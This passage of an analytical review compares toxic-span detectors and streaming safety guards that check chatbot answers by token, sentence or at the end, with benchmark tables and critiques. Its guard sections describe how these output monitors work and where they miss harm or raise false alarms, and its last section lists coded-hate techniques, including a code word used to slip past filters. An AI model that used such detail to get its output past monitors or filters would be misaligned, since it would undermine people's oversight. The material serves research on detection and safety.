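Inconsistent labels seem to limit all the methods. Dale and colleagues listed the 20 words their detector most often marked wrongly and the 20 it most often missed. "Dumb", "ignorant", "loser" and "crap" are on both lists, because the raters marked them in some comments but not in others. The team suspects that this ambiguity may cap F1 at around 0.7, roughly what the winners scored. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found that about 10% of the spans did not line up with whole words.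 Some began with a space, and others were a single stray letter. Correcting these boundaries raised their detector's F1 from 0.664 to 0.697 on a small validation set, a larger gain than they got from any change to the model.

Toxicity is harder to detect when it depends on context. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs's detector missed "poorly" in a remark about "poorly built Russian houses". Raters had marked the word, though it is not offensive in itself. The detector also marked words that only name a group. When the researchers swapped "black" and "white" in a comment, it marked "black" in both versions and "white" in neither. It marked "immigrants" after "Mexican" but not after "American". Token scores show this kind of bias more clearly than a single score for the comment would, because they identify the word responsible.

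Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many teams struggled most with comments that had no toxic span, because their systems seemed to always mark something. They add that subtle toxicity can come from features spread across the text, whereas the systems had learned to mark the most negative words. Longer spans were also rarer and more dependent on context than single words.

### Training on comments and tokens together

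Dale and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage of marked spans with 140,000 comments that had only whole-comment labels. Their model gives each of the n tokens a score s and combines these into a score for the comment:

S = σ(α + β × (s₁^γ + s₂^γ + … + sₙ^γ) / n)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula is a mean with three settings, α, β and γ, that the model learns during training. If γ is above 1, small scores shrink much more than large ones, which reduces dilution. In the earlier example, one part scores 0.9 and the other 19 score 0.05. That text's mean is about twice that of a text in which every part scores 0.05 when γ = 1, and about 17 times as large when γ = 2.

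The model trained first on the 140,000 comments and then on the contest's spans scored 68.3, compared with 67.8 for the same base model trained on the spans alone. This difference means little, because the team estimates that scores vary randomly by about 0.9 points between training runs. The extra comments helped considerably when the model had between 10 and 1,000 span-marked comments to learn from, but the benefit became insignificant at around 3,000. Whole-comment labels are therefore a useful substitute when span labels are scarce, which they usually are, since marking spans costs about three times as much.

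### Good classifiers that locate toxicity badly

Two of the ToxicSpans detectors learned only from whole-comment labels. The researchers marked a token as toxic if its attention weight, which controls how much it contributes when the network combines information, passed a threshold. They also measured how well each network separated toxic comments from harmless ones, using AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

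| Network | AUC for whole comments | F1 for spans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.1% | 49.1 |
| BiLSTM | 90.9% | 57.7 |
| BiLSTM with 80,000 more comments in training | 94.2% | 58.8 |

BERT was clearly better than the BiLSTM at recognizing toxic comments but clearly worse at showing where the toxicity was. The speech recognizers in the previous section had a similar fault: they identified which sounds a recording contained without locating them. With more whole-comment labels, the BiLSTM improved at both tasks and almost matched the BiLSTM trained on marked spans. However, the researchers used comments with marked spans to choose the attention thresholds, so even these detectors needed some span labels.

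BERT may have had information about where the toxicity was despite its low span score. By its last layer, each token's representation contains information from the rest of the comment, so a high attention weight may not point to the word that mattered. Schouten and colleagues applied four other methods of extracting influential words to a single BERT classifier. On the contest's comments, F1 ranged from 33.7 with DeepLIFT to 57.6 with Integrated Gradients. Since the classifier was the same each time, the differences come from the extraction method.

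In the contest itself, the best detector of this kind scored 59.9 using BERT. Another scored 58.9 using logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and is close to a word list. BERT's ability to use context hardly helped it find the words that raters mark.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also found that even models that classified posts very well scored low on measures of how well the words they relied on matched the words people highlighted. Its dataset contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. For posts that most raters called hateful or offensive, two or three raters also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted about 5.5 words or other tokens per post, while the average post has 23. The researchers used lists of offensive terms to find the posts, so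 the dataset probably contains more explicit abuse than a random sample would.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested several models on HateXplain. The models below all learned from the highlighted words as well as the labels, but in different ways.

| Model | Accuracy for whole posts | F1 for highlighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues' original method | 0.70 | 0.41 |
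| Attention trained to match the majority's highlights | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Attention trained to match the share of raters who highlighted each token | 0.68 | 0.68 |

These models classify posts about equally well but differ widely in how well they locate the words that people highlight. The last row also suggests that a majority vote discards useful information, since it treats a word that one rater in three highlighted the same as a word that nobody highlighted. Using the share of raters who highlighted each word preserves that difference. Raters agreed only moderately on which words to highlight, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

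The post labels have problems too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) introduced the method in the second row. The model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two specialists who reviewed these cases considered the label problematic in 335. For example, some posts labeled normal contained derogatory language about a group. Some of the labels the model matched may also be wrong, but the specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so the model's true accuracy remains unknown.

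### Moving a detector to another dataset

Once a detector is in use, the text it is run on will contain insults that were not in its training data. Schouten and colleagues simulated this by training on the SemEval comments and testing on HateXplain, and vice versa. They compared BERT, word lists built from the training spans, and four ready-made lists of abusive words. The table gives F1 on toxic texts only and includes only the best ready-made list for each dataset.

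| Tested on | Trained on | BERT | List built from training spans | Best ready-made list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | SemEval | 64.4 | 59.8 | 46.1 |
| SemEval | HateXplain | 25.7 | 13.6 | 46.1 |
| HateXplain | HateXplain | 74.9 | 64.7 | 47.4 |
| HateXplain | SemEval | 42.7 | 24.6 | 47.4 |

BERT lost a large part of its score when transferred to a different dataset, and the lists built from training spans lost even more. The four ready-made lists need no training, so their scores didn't change. All four beat the transferred BERT on the SemEval comments, and two beat it on HateXplain. BERT scored 25.7 on SemEval, only slightly above the 20 it would get by marking nothing.

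The researchers then examined 75 errors per method on each dataset. On the SemEval comments, 32% of BERT's errors involved missing an explicitly toxic word, compared with 2% for the word list. On HateXplain, the figures were 21% and 20%, so the evidence that BERT misses more explicit words comes almost entirely from SemEval. In 31% of the word list's errors on the SemEval comments, it found a toxic word inside a harmless one, such as "lame" in "blame". Matching whole words would prevent this, but the list would then miss forms such as "stupidity".

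Part of the drop may come from different instructions rather than different language, though one such difference, the marking of targeted groups, explains little of it. SemEval's raters extracted toxic words, while HateXplain's raters justified a label, which can mean highlighting the group under attack. "White" is one of the three most common content words in HateXplain's highlights for offensive posts. But only about 2% of BERT's errors on the SemEval comments involved wrongly marking the name of a target.

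BERT is also old and small by 2026 standards, and two datasets are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Similar datasets are scarce; *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes HateXplain as one of the few English hate-speech datasets with human highlights, and adds word-level highlights for Hindi, Telugu and English.

### Large language models as span detectors

*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) tested whether large language models could find toxic spans when simply asked. Its dataset, TRuST, combines texts from five earlier datasets, including ToxicSpans and HateXplain. Students relabeled 11,498 of the texts, and the 5,506 toxic ones received span labels. Agreement on the spans was 0.55 (Krippendorff's alpha). In a third of the cases with span labels, the span was the entire sentence, which suggests that toxicity often can't be located in anything smaller than the sentence,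 even when raters can mark single words.

The large models received instructions but no training examples, while the smaller encoder models trained on TRuST.

| Model | F1 for toxic or not | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoders (RoBERTa for toxicity, SpanBERT for spans) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
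| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

All the models were about equally good at judging whether a text was toxic, but their span scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.70. Much of this variation comes from how many words each model marked. Llama's marks were usually right but covered only 22% of the toxic words, whereas GPT-4o marked many words, often wrongly. SpanBERT could learn from thousands of examples how much the students tended to highlight. The large models lacked this training, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they understood the texts less well. Showing them up to six similar examples helped some of them, but none scored higher than SpanBERT. These models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the ranking may no longer hold.

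TRuST is also the only one of these datasets with a substantial amount of machine-written text. About 40% of its test texts are statements about social groups written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher on these than on texts by people. This is weak evidence about accuracy on today's chatbots, whose answers are longer, more varied and usually polite. The other datasets consist of short posts by people, typically a few dozen words long, so they can't be used to measure how well a detector finds one toxic sentence in a long answer. ToxicSpans and the SemEval data also can't be used to measure how often a detector marks words in harmless comments, because they contain only toxic ones.

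### Why code-review comments give higher scores

Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023), in *ToxiSpanSE*, collected spans for 3,757 toxic comments that programmers left when reviewing each other's code, and trained a detector on these and about 16,000 harmless comments. Its F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.63 on ToxicSpans and 0.71 in the contest.

The scores measure slightly different things. Sarker and colleagues split comments into sentences, compared tokens instead of characters, and calculated the 0.88 only from sentences in which the raters had marked a span. Sentences without a span had a separate score of 0.92. The ToxicSpans score averages over comments with and without spans, but that averaging doesn't explain the gap, because SpanBERT's error counts imply an F1 of only about 0.6 on the ToxicSpans comments that have a span.

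A more likely reason is that the labels are more consistent. Two raters marked every toxic comment, following a detailed rulebook that was also used for the original toxicity labels. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha. They then discussed the 928 comments on which they differed and settled each one. ToxicSpans instead used a vote among crowd workers who never spoke to each other. A typical disagreement between the two raters was whether to mark "sucks" or "sucks horribly". A detector can learn a convention for such cases if the raters apply it consistently.

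The vocabulary is probably also narrower. The comments come from four software projects, and much of the rudeness consists of familiar swear words aimed at code. A list of only 167 words reached an F1 of 0.69. The detector's misses were mostly unusual phrasings, such as "Your brain is deficient", but it missed all the toxic spans in only 235 sentences. False alarms were much more common, at 2,226 sentences, including one in which a programmer called their own design stupid and one that mentioned a software library named WTF.

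## Head-to-head tests of guards that check an answer by token, by sentence or at the end

A detector processes a forum comment after it is complete, but chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Whoever runs the chatbot therefore has to decide when to check the answer as well as how. Researchers have built guards that check after every token, after every sentence or only at the end, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare them. Nearly all of these tests cover harmful content in general, not only insults and hate.

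### Why streaming forces a choice of unit

When a guard checks only complete answers, a company can show the text as the model generates it and withdraw the answer if the guard flags it, but the user may already have read it. The company can instead hold back the whole answer, which means a ten-second wait for a 400-token answer from a model that generates 40 tokens per second.

A third option is to run the same guard repeatedly on the unfinished answer, but this takes a lot of computation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated it by resubmitting all the text so far to Generative Qwen3Guard after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token answer, the guard runs 32 times and reads 16,896 tokens in total, 16.5 times the length of the answer. Stream Qwen3Guard reads each token once, so its processing time grows almost in proportion to the answer's length.

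Repeated checking also requires the guard to score unfinished answers. If it was trained only on complete answers, its score for a fragment such as "To get into the account, first" may be close to arbitrary. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the training-inference gap, and they built their guard to close it.

### How four streaming guards work

**Streaming Content Monitor (SCM)**, by Li and colleagues, is a Qwen2.5 language model with its word-predicting layer replaced by two scorers. One scores every token from the hidden state at that point. The other judges the complete answer from the hidden state at the last token. The second scorer exists only during training, where it is meant to give the hidden states some knowledge of how answers tend to continue. Training minimizes

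L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_hol + β × L_logic

L_tok measures errors on the token labels, L_hol measures errors on the whole-answer label, and α and β set the weights. L_logic is the negative logarithm of the agreement between the whole-answer score and the highest token score, calculated with the formula given earlier. It is large when the answer scores high but none of its tokens does. In use, SCM stops the answer at the kth flagged token. The largest version (7 billion parameters) flags tokens that score at least 0.7 and stops at the fourth.

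**Stream Qwen3Guard** (Qwen3Guard-Stream in most comparisons) also scores every token. Its token labels are derived from whole-answer labels using the sampled continuations described earlier, so it learns whether the answer has become unsafe, not which words are responsible. It assigns each token a severity level and a harm category, and raises a flag only when it rates two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial, which suppresses isolated errors.

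**NExT-Guard** has no token labels at all. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state h as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the largest few numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. The individual entries of z, called features, often respond to a recognizable topic, such as violence or personal data. To find the useful ones, the *NExT-Guard* team takes texts labeled safe or unsafe as a whole and records each feature's highest value in each text. Each feature then gets a score:

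s = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts)

Suppose a feature averages 4 in unsafe texts and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Its score is 1. With standard deviations of 8 and 4, its score would be 0.25, because the feature would vary too much to be reliable. The method typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. At each new token, it multiplies their current values by their scores, adds up the results and stops the answer if the sum passes a threshold. The team calls this training-free. The final guard needs no training, but someone still has to train the autoencoder and label whole texts.

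**SentGuard**, by Yu and colleagues, is a 4-billion-parameter model that outputs a verdict of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" at the end of each sentence. A buffer delays what the user sees, so while the chatbot writes its third sentence, SentGuard checks the answer up to the end of the second, and the user sees only the first. SentGuard can therefore stop unsafe text before anyone reads it, if it detects it in time.

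SentGuard's training set, StreamSafe, contains about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 unfinished ones. Each unsafe answer is marked with the sentence where unsafe evidence first appears. Yu and colleagues labeled up to two prefixes ending before that sentence as safe. They labeled up to three prefixes ending at or after it as unsafe, along with the complete answer. SentGuard is therefore trained on the same kind of partial answers it will have to classify.

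### How much training on complete answers costs

Li and colleagues measured the training-inference gap on FineHarm, a dataset of 29,082 answers that they built for SCM. They trained ordinary whole-answer classifiers and tested each one on complete answers and then on every prefix. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Base model | Whole-answer classifier, complete answers | Same classifier, prefixes | SCM, prefixes |
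|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

SCM stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. The most striking comparison, 97.45 to 78.60 in the last row, is against a weak baseline, the 7B classifier. Even with complete answers, that classifier scored more than five points below the 1.5B one, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. The 1.5B classifier with complete answers scored slightly higher than every version of SCM.

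A simpler explanation for the 78.60 than unfamiliarity with fragments is that the 7B classifier was probably flagging almost every reply to a harmful prompt. It was reacting to the prompt because the answer had not yet given it anything else to go on. On prefixes, it caught 98.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 36.8% of harmless ones. In FineHarm, 98.8% of the harmful answers and 37.5% of the harmless ones are replies to harmful prompts, so a rule that ignored the answer and flagged every reply to a harmful prompt would score about 78.4. Stricter settings might also have helped both the 1.5B and 7B classifiers, since Li and colleagues tried thresholds up to 0.9 and values of k up to 10, and both classifiers ended up at the two maximums.

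A cleaner experiment still shows the gap. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) attached a small detector with a running memory to a frozen language model. They trained the detector in two ways, both using only whole-answer labels, and scored it on answers to prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset.

| Training | F1 judging by the last token | F1 if any token can stop the answer |
|---|---|---|
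| Match the label at the last token | 0.843 | 0.509 |
| Also constrain the earlier tokens | 0.846 | 0.833 |

Both rows use the same detector, data and labels. The second method pushes the scores of the last ten tokens toward the answer's label and those of the first ten toward "harmless", and discourages the score from jumping in between. This barely changed the verdict on the complete answer but made the detector usable while the answer was still being written. Without the memory, the same constraints lowered the streaming score on WildGuard from 0.50 to 0.41, although they raised it on three other benchmarks.

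Kelp's constraint on the first ten tokens assumes that an answer starts out harmless and turns harmful later. Some answers are harmful from the first token, including replies that open with an insult and most of the unsafe answers in HaloGuard's first training set. Kelp's training would teach it to score the start of such answers as harmless.

Li, Wu and colleagues also point out that most tests of streaming guards replay finished answers, often from older models, rather than answers from the model being guarded. Their own benchmark contains 268,000 pairs of prompts and answers from ten models, labeled by another language model. A version of Kelp for Qwen3-8B did nearly as well when trained on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, but notably worse when trained on answers from a Llama model. A streaming guard's score on another model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will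 work in a particular product.

### What SCM's token labels contain

SCM's results are weaker evidence for token-level labels than they seem. It learned from a label on every word of 29,082 answers, but those labels came from judgments of whole sentences. Li and colleagues asked a language model to split each answer into sentences and mark the harmful ones. They then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful, and everything else as harmless. In "Only an idiot would miss that", for example, "miss" would get the same label as "idiot".

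These are sentence labels with the function words removed. A guard trained on them can learn which sentences are harmful, and that nouns matter more than prepositions, but not which noun makes a sentence harmful. SCM-7B mostly stops on nouns and verbs, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But training on labels that mark only content words would probably produce the same pattern even if it didn't.

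The researchers first tried two finer methods of labeling words. One marked words to which an uncensored model and a safety-trained model gave very different probabilities. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless, and marked the deleted words. After inspecting the results by hand, the researchers judged neither method good enough. An SCM trained on the content-word labels scored 97.91, compared with 92.76 for the deletion method and 89.92 for the probability method.

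Those scores measure whether SCM stopped the right answers, not whether it found the right words, and a label that covers a whole sentence has an obvious advantage when the task is to collect four flagged tokens quickly. Li and colleagues also found that SCM did worse, with frequent false alarms, when they gave the token labels no weight, so labels below the level of the answer do help. The paper doesn't test whether word labels help more than sentence labels, which would require retraining SCM with every word in a harmful sentence marked.

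### Sentence checks compared with token checks

Yu and colleagues argue that token-level guards are unstable and prone to false alarms because single tokens carry too little meaning to judge, and that whole-answer guards act too late. SentGuard, their compromise, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones, averaged over five benchmarks. The table compares it with the token-level and whole-answer versions of Qwen3Guard, both with 8 billion parameters. SentGuard's false-positive rate on StreamSafe is derived from its average.

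| Benchmark | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences: SentGuard / token-level / whole-answer | Harmless answers flagged at any point: SentGuard / token-level / whole-answer |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% / 76.6% / 79.8% | 7.9% / 10.8% / 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% / 92.0% / 95.0% | 15.2% / 15.3% / 20.2% |
| XSTest | 92.3% / 89.7% / 91.0% | 4.6% / 3.8% / 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% / 52.8% / 71.5% | 4.5% / 4.0% / 7.9% |
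| StreamSafe | 89.8% / 36.9% / 52.0% | 4.8% / 12.6% / 45.4% |

The token-level guard has fewer false positives than its whole-answer counterpart on all five benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that token-level guards are prone to false alarms. It also catches fewer unsafe answers within two sentences, so part of the reason is that it's slower to flag anything. The test protocol may also favor it. Yu and colleagues describe revealing answers to the guards one sentence at a time, so a stray flag in the middle of a sentence may not have counted.

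SentGuard's advantage in false positives comes almost entirely from StreamSafe, the benchmark whose training set it was trained on. On the other four benchmarks, it wrongly flags an average of 8.1% of harmless answers, against 8.5% for the token-level guard. Its main advantage is catching unsafe answers early, especially on WildGuardTest.

Checking by sentence doesn't seem to be the cause. Yu and colleagues trained a second version of SentGuard on complete answers only and also ran it at the end of every sentence. On WildGuardTest it caught 61.27% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 88.73% for the version also trained on prefixes. On StreamSafe the figures were 66.92% and 89.75%. Both versions check by sentence, so the difference comes from the training data. Changing the base model, from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, made almost no difference on StreamSafe.

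This comparison lacks false-positive rates, so some of the gain could come from a guard that flags answers more readily, whether or not they are harmful. Yu and colleagues argue that the gains can't come only from a shift in threshold because they persist at later sentences, but a lower threshold would raise detection there too. The full version wrongly flags only 4.5% of the harmless answers in WildGuardTest, which is better evidence against indiscriminate flagging.

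SentGuard's "sentences" are also shorter than ordinary sentences, because it splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, with no exception for abbreviations or decimal numbers. The average piece is about ten tokens long, so "within two sentences" means within roughly 20 tokens.

Some token-level guards report a score about that often. *PGuard* describes a detector built into the language model it protects. It can score every token, but its classification tests used only one score every ten tokens. Its training labels cover segments of text rather than single tokens or sentences, and training corrects the detector only at selected positions near the end of each segment. Segment labels avoid the expense of labeling every token but still show roughly where the harm is.

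PGuard's main addition is to combine hidden states from several layers of the model, with weights that change from token to token. It also comes in versions with and without a memory of earlier tokens. With Qwen3-8B as the protected model, the version without memory averaged an F1 of 0.815 on answers across eight benchmarks, and the two versions with memory averaged 0.845 and 0.858. The memory is redundant in principle, because the hidden state at each token already reflects the earlier text, but it seems to make evidence from earlier tokens easier to use.

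None of these experiments directly compares token-level with sentence-level checking, which would require training one model on one dataset and varying only how often it checks. SentGuard and Stream Qwen3Guard also differ in training data, size, labels and form of output, and any of these could explain the gap between them.

### NExT-Guard's lead and the two versions of SafeRLHF

*NExT-Guard* reports that its guard had the highest average F1 of those tested, on both prompts and answers. On prompts it scored 90.8, compared with 88.6 for the best guard that reads the complete text and 84.4 for the next-best streaming guard. On answers it scored 84.3, compared with 78.0 and 77.0 respectively, but that lead comes from a single benchmark.

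| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | Average | Average without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, whole-answer | 63.7 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, token-level | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 82.8 |
| SCM-7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 81.9 |

On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scores below every other guard in the table. On Aegis2.0, it matches the best streaming guard but scores below several whole-answer guards. Without SafeRLHF, it would rank fourth of these five guards.

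SafeRLHF scores also vary strangely between papers. LlamaGuard3-8B, a Meta guard that checks whole answers, has an F1 of 44.1 in one paper and 88.7 in another.

| Guard | *NExT-Guard* | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Yu and colleagues | *PGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 44.1 | 45.2 | 88.7 | – |
| WildGuard-7B | 62.9 | 64.2 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, whole-answer | 63.2 | 64.2 or 70.5 | 93.2 | 90.9 |
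| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | – | – | 80.0 |

The Qwen Team gives two scores for its guard because "controversial" can count as safe or unsafe. Every column covers the same guards, so the tests must differ.

The papers are probably using different selections of answers, or different labels, under the same name. SafeRLHF grades harm by severity, so one version might contain many more borderline cases. Harmful answers may also be much rarer in the first two columns, which would lower precision and therefore F1, but that can't fully explain the low scores there. In Yu and colleagues' streaming test on this benchmark, WildGuard flagged 26% of the harmless answers and LlamaGuard3 only 15%. Rarer harmful answers should therefore lower WildGuard's F1 more than LlamaGuard3's, yet WildGuard is 19 points ahead in those two columns.

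The version matters for interpreting NExT-Guard's score of 88.8. Its rivals' scores in the same column are all within about 1.5 points of those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* when "controversial" counts as safe, so they probably come from the low-scoring version. A score of 88.8 would be extraordinary there, though it would be ordinary on the other version. When the PGuard team tested NExT-Guard on the version where most guards score about 90, it got 80.0, the lowest result of the 14 guards and variants. The average of 84.3 deserves little weight until somebody reruns all the guards on the same answers, although this evidence doesn't prove that the 88.8 came from a different version than the rivals' scores.

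The PGuard team, whose own guard is a competitor, retested three of the four designs on eight answer benchmarks. Stream Qwen3Guard averaged 0.830, SCM 0.782 and NExT-Guard 0.634. The NExT-Guard test is the least fair because the team ran it on the general-purpose Qwen3-8B instead of the guard model used for the original results, and had to choose the threshold themselves. NExT-Guard's lowest score was 0.179, on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

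SCM's retest average of 0.782 is more informative than the 97.45. SCM scored 0.973 on FineHarm, as it had in its own paper, but only 0.646 on S-Eval and 0.590 on XSTest. Several guards that weren't built around FineHarm also scored above 0.97 on it, so FineHarm is an easy test, and a high score there is weak evidence of how well SCM would do elsewhere. The two highest averages in the retest, 0.881 and 0.866, belong to guards that write a verdict on the complete answer, although the best PGuard variant came close at 0.860.

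### Time and tokens saved

Yu and colleagues also object that a token-level guard has to run too often. This applies to a separate model that reprocesses the text from the start at every token, but most token-level guards don't work that way. Kelp reuses hidden states the chatbot already computed. In a test with a 1,000-token prompt, it raised the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, or about 0.42 milliseconds per token. PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total time on a model with 122 billion parameters.

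SentGuard is a separate model, but its buffer hides most of the delay. Yu and colleagues simulated answers of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check:

| Method | Added delay |
|---|---|
| One check at the end | 36 ms |
| Stop writing after each piece and wait for the check | 576 ms |
| Check each piece while the model writes the next | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens per second |

At 40 tokens per second, the model takes 250 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each check finishes long before the next piece is ready, and only the last check adds to the total time. The reader still waits a little under 0.3 seconds for the first piece to be written and checked. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes faster than SentGuard can check, and the added delay rises to about 0.1 seconds.

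Stopping early also saves computation. SentGuard stopped unsafe answers after 4.7% of their tokens on WildGuardTest, avoiding an average of 451 tokens per answer, and after 26.7% on BeaverTails, avoiding an average of 64. Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp by replacing each answer it flagged with a standard refusal. This cut the share of harmful answers users would receive from 16.5% to 2.0%, while the chatbot's score for general helpfulness fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

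### Stopping before the harm appears

Speed is an advantage only if the guard is reacting to the harm in the answer. The usual measures can't show whether it is, because they count tokens or sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins. A guard that flags the opening words "Certainly, here is" gets full credit if the answer later turns out to be harmful.

*NExT-Guard* had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, and compared the position of the first marked token with the point at which each guard intervened. NExT-Guard's interventions were spread over the answers in much the same way as the human marks. SCM-7B and Stream Qwen3Guard intervened near the beginning far more often than the first marked token appeared there. The paper concludes that training on token labels makes guards overreact to keywords.

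Stopping early is part of SCM's purpose. Li and colleagues train the hidden states with the aim of making each token score reflect the whole answer, including the part the model hasn't written yet. If an answer will turn harmful, stopping it before the harm appears is better than stopping it afterward. All 300 answers contained unsafe text, so none of these early stops was a false alarm about the answer as a whole. Predicting harm could cause false alarms on harmless answers that begin like harmful ones, but this test includes no harmless answers.

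The choice of answers also favors NExT-Guard. The test uses answers whose unsafe parts were easy to locate, which probably means explicit content in a few recognizable words. A guard that reacts to the meaning of the current token should do well on these. The test leaves out answers in which harm builds up gradually, because they have no clear starting point, but prediction might be most useful there. Comparing overall distributions is also a weak check. If harm begins early in one answer and late in another, a guard that fires late in the first and early in the second can match the distribution perfectly and still be wrong on both.

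The Qwen Team ran a similar test that matched flags to answers one by one and got a more favorable result for its own guard. People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and Stream Qwen3Guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of cases. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a flag on the first word of a harmful sentence is a hit in the Qwen Team's test but can count as early in the other test if the harmful word comes at the end. The Qwen Team also dropped answers on which its annotators disagreed, so its sample leans toward clear cases as well. On 569 answers that included the model's reasoning, where the text is longer and less orderly, the team used a looser measure and found that the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

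SCM's average of 18% doesn't show whether it predicts harm or reacts to it. A typical harmful answer in FineHarm has about 21 sentences, so 18% is nearly four sentences. Almost half the sentences in these answers are labeled harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly, so in most answers SCM would already have processed a harmful sentence by then.

Predicting harm also requires earlier text that signals it. In these benchmarks the signal is often in the prompt, such as a request for help breaking into an email account. An insult in an otherwise helpful answer usually comes without warning. For example, "The formula counts the header row" gives no sign that the next sentence will call the reader an idiot. Only 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful answers (about 1.2%) are replies to harmless prompts, so SCM's score on that dataset is almost no evidence of how quickly it would catch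 such an insult.

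## Tests on implicit toxicity, where no single word is toxic

Many demeaning remarks contain no insulting word, so a reader has to infer what the writer means. Researchers test detectors on such remarks with datasets of implicit hate, most of which consist of short social media posts. Detectors often fail on these posts, even though each post is only a sentence or two long and the detector processes all of it.

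### How a remark can demean without a toxic word

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) sorts implicit hate in tweets from American hate groups into six classes. *ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of rhetorical techniques for comments on a French forum. The table draws on both lists, and its examples are invented remarks about an imaginary place called Northtown.

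| Method | Remark | What the reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "Lock your bike, the Northtown bus is here." | People from Northtown steal |
| Irony | "Another Northtown driver. I feel safer already." | Northtowners drive badly |
| Coded reference | "The pool was full of 'tourists' again." | On this forum, "tourists" means Northtowners |
| Feigned benevolence | "I just worry that Northtown children would struggle at our school." | They are less able and should stay away |
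| Pseudo-rational argument | "Northtown's exam results are lower, so not hiring from there is simple logic." | The average justifies rejecting every individual |
| Grievance | "Northtown gets its own festival. When is ours?" | The writer's group is the real victim |
| Inferiority | "Funny how the nicest streets have no Northtowners." | Northtowners make a place worse |
| Veiled threat | "Northtown people should remember they are guests here." | Somebody could take away their rights |

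The remaining Latent Hatred class, incitement, includes praise for a hate group or its ideas, which may not mention the target at all.

Several of these remarks could be sincere. A teacher might really worry about children changing schools, and only the writer's intention or the rest of the conversation would show whether the remark was sincere. ToxiFrench has a separate category for messages too vague to judge without more context, and others for messages that quote a toxic idea to criticize or report it.

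A coded reference differs from the other methods because a single word carries the harm, but only for readers who know the code. Some French forum users write "Suédois" (Swedes) to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent and avoid filters. A word list that included "Suédois" would also flag comments about actual Swedes.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, object that the Latent Hatred classes follow no single criterion. Irony is a way of speaking, while a threat is a kind of message, so one tweet can be both. Their own scheme covers only how a writer hides the meaning, through irony, metaphor, pun, abbreviation, idiom or argot (insiders' slang). It is also hard to apply, since three annotators who sorted 200 Chinese posts into a longer version of the list agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.43).

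### How researchers built Latent Hatred and ToxiGen

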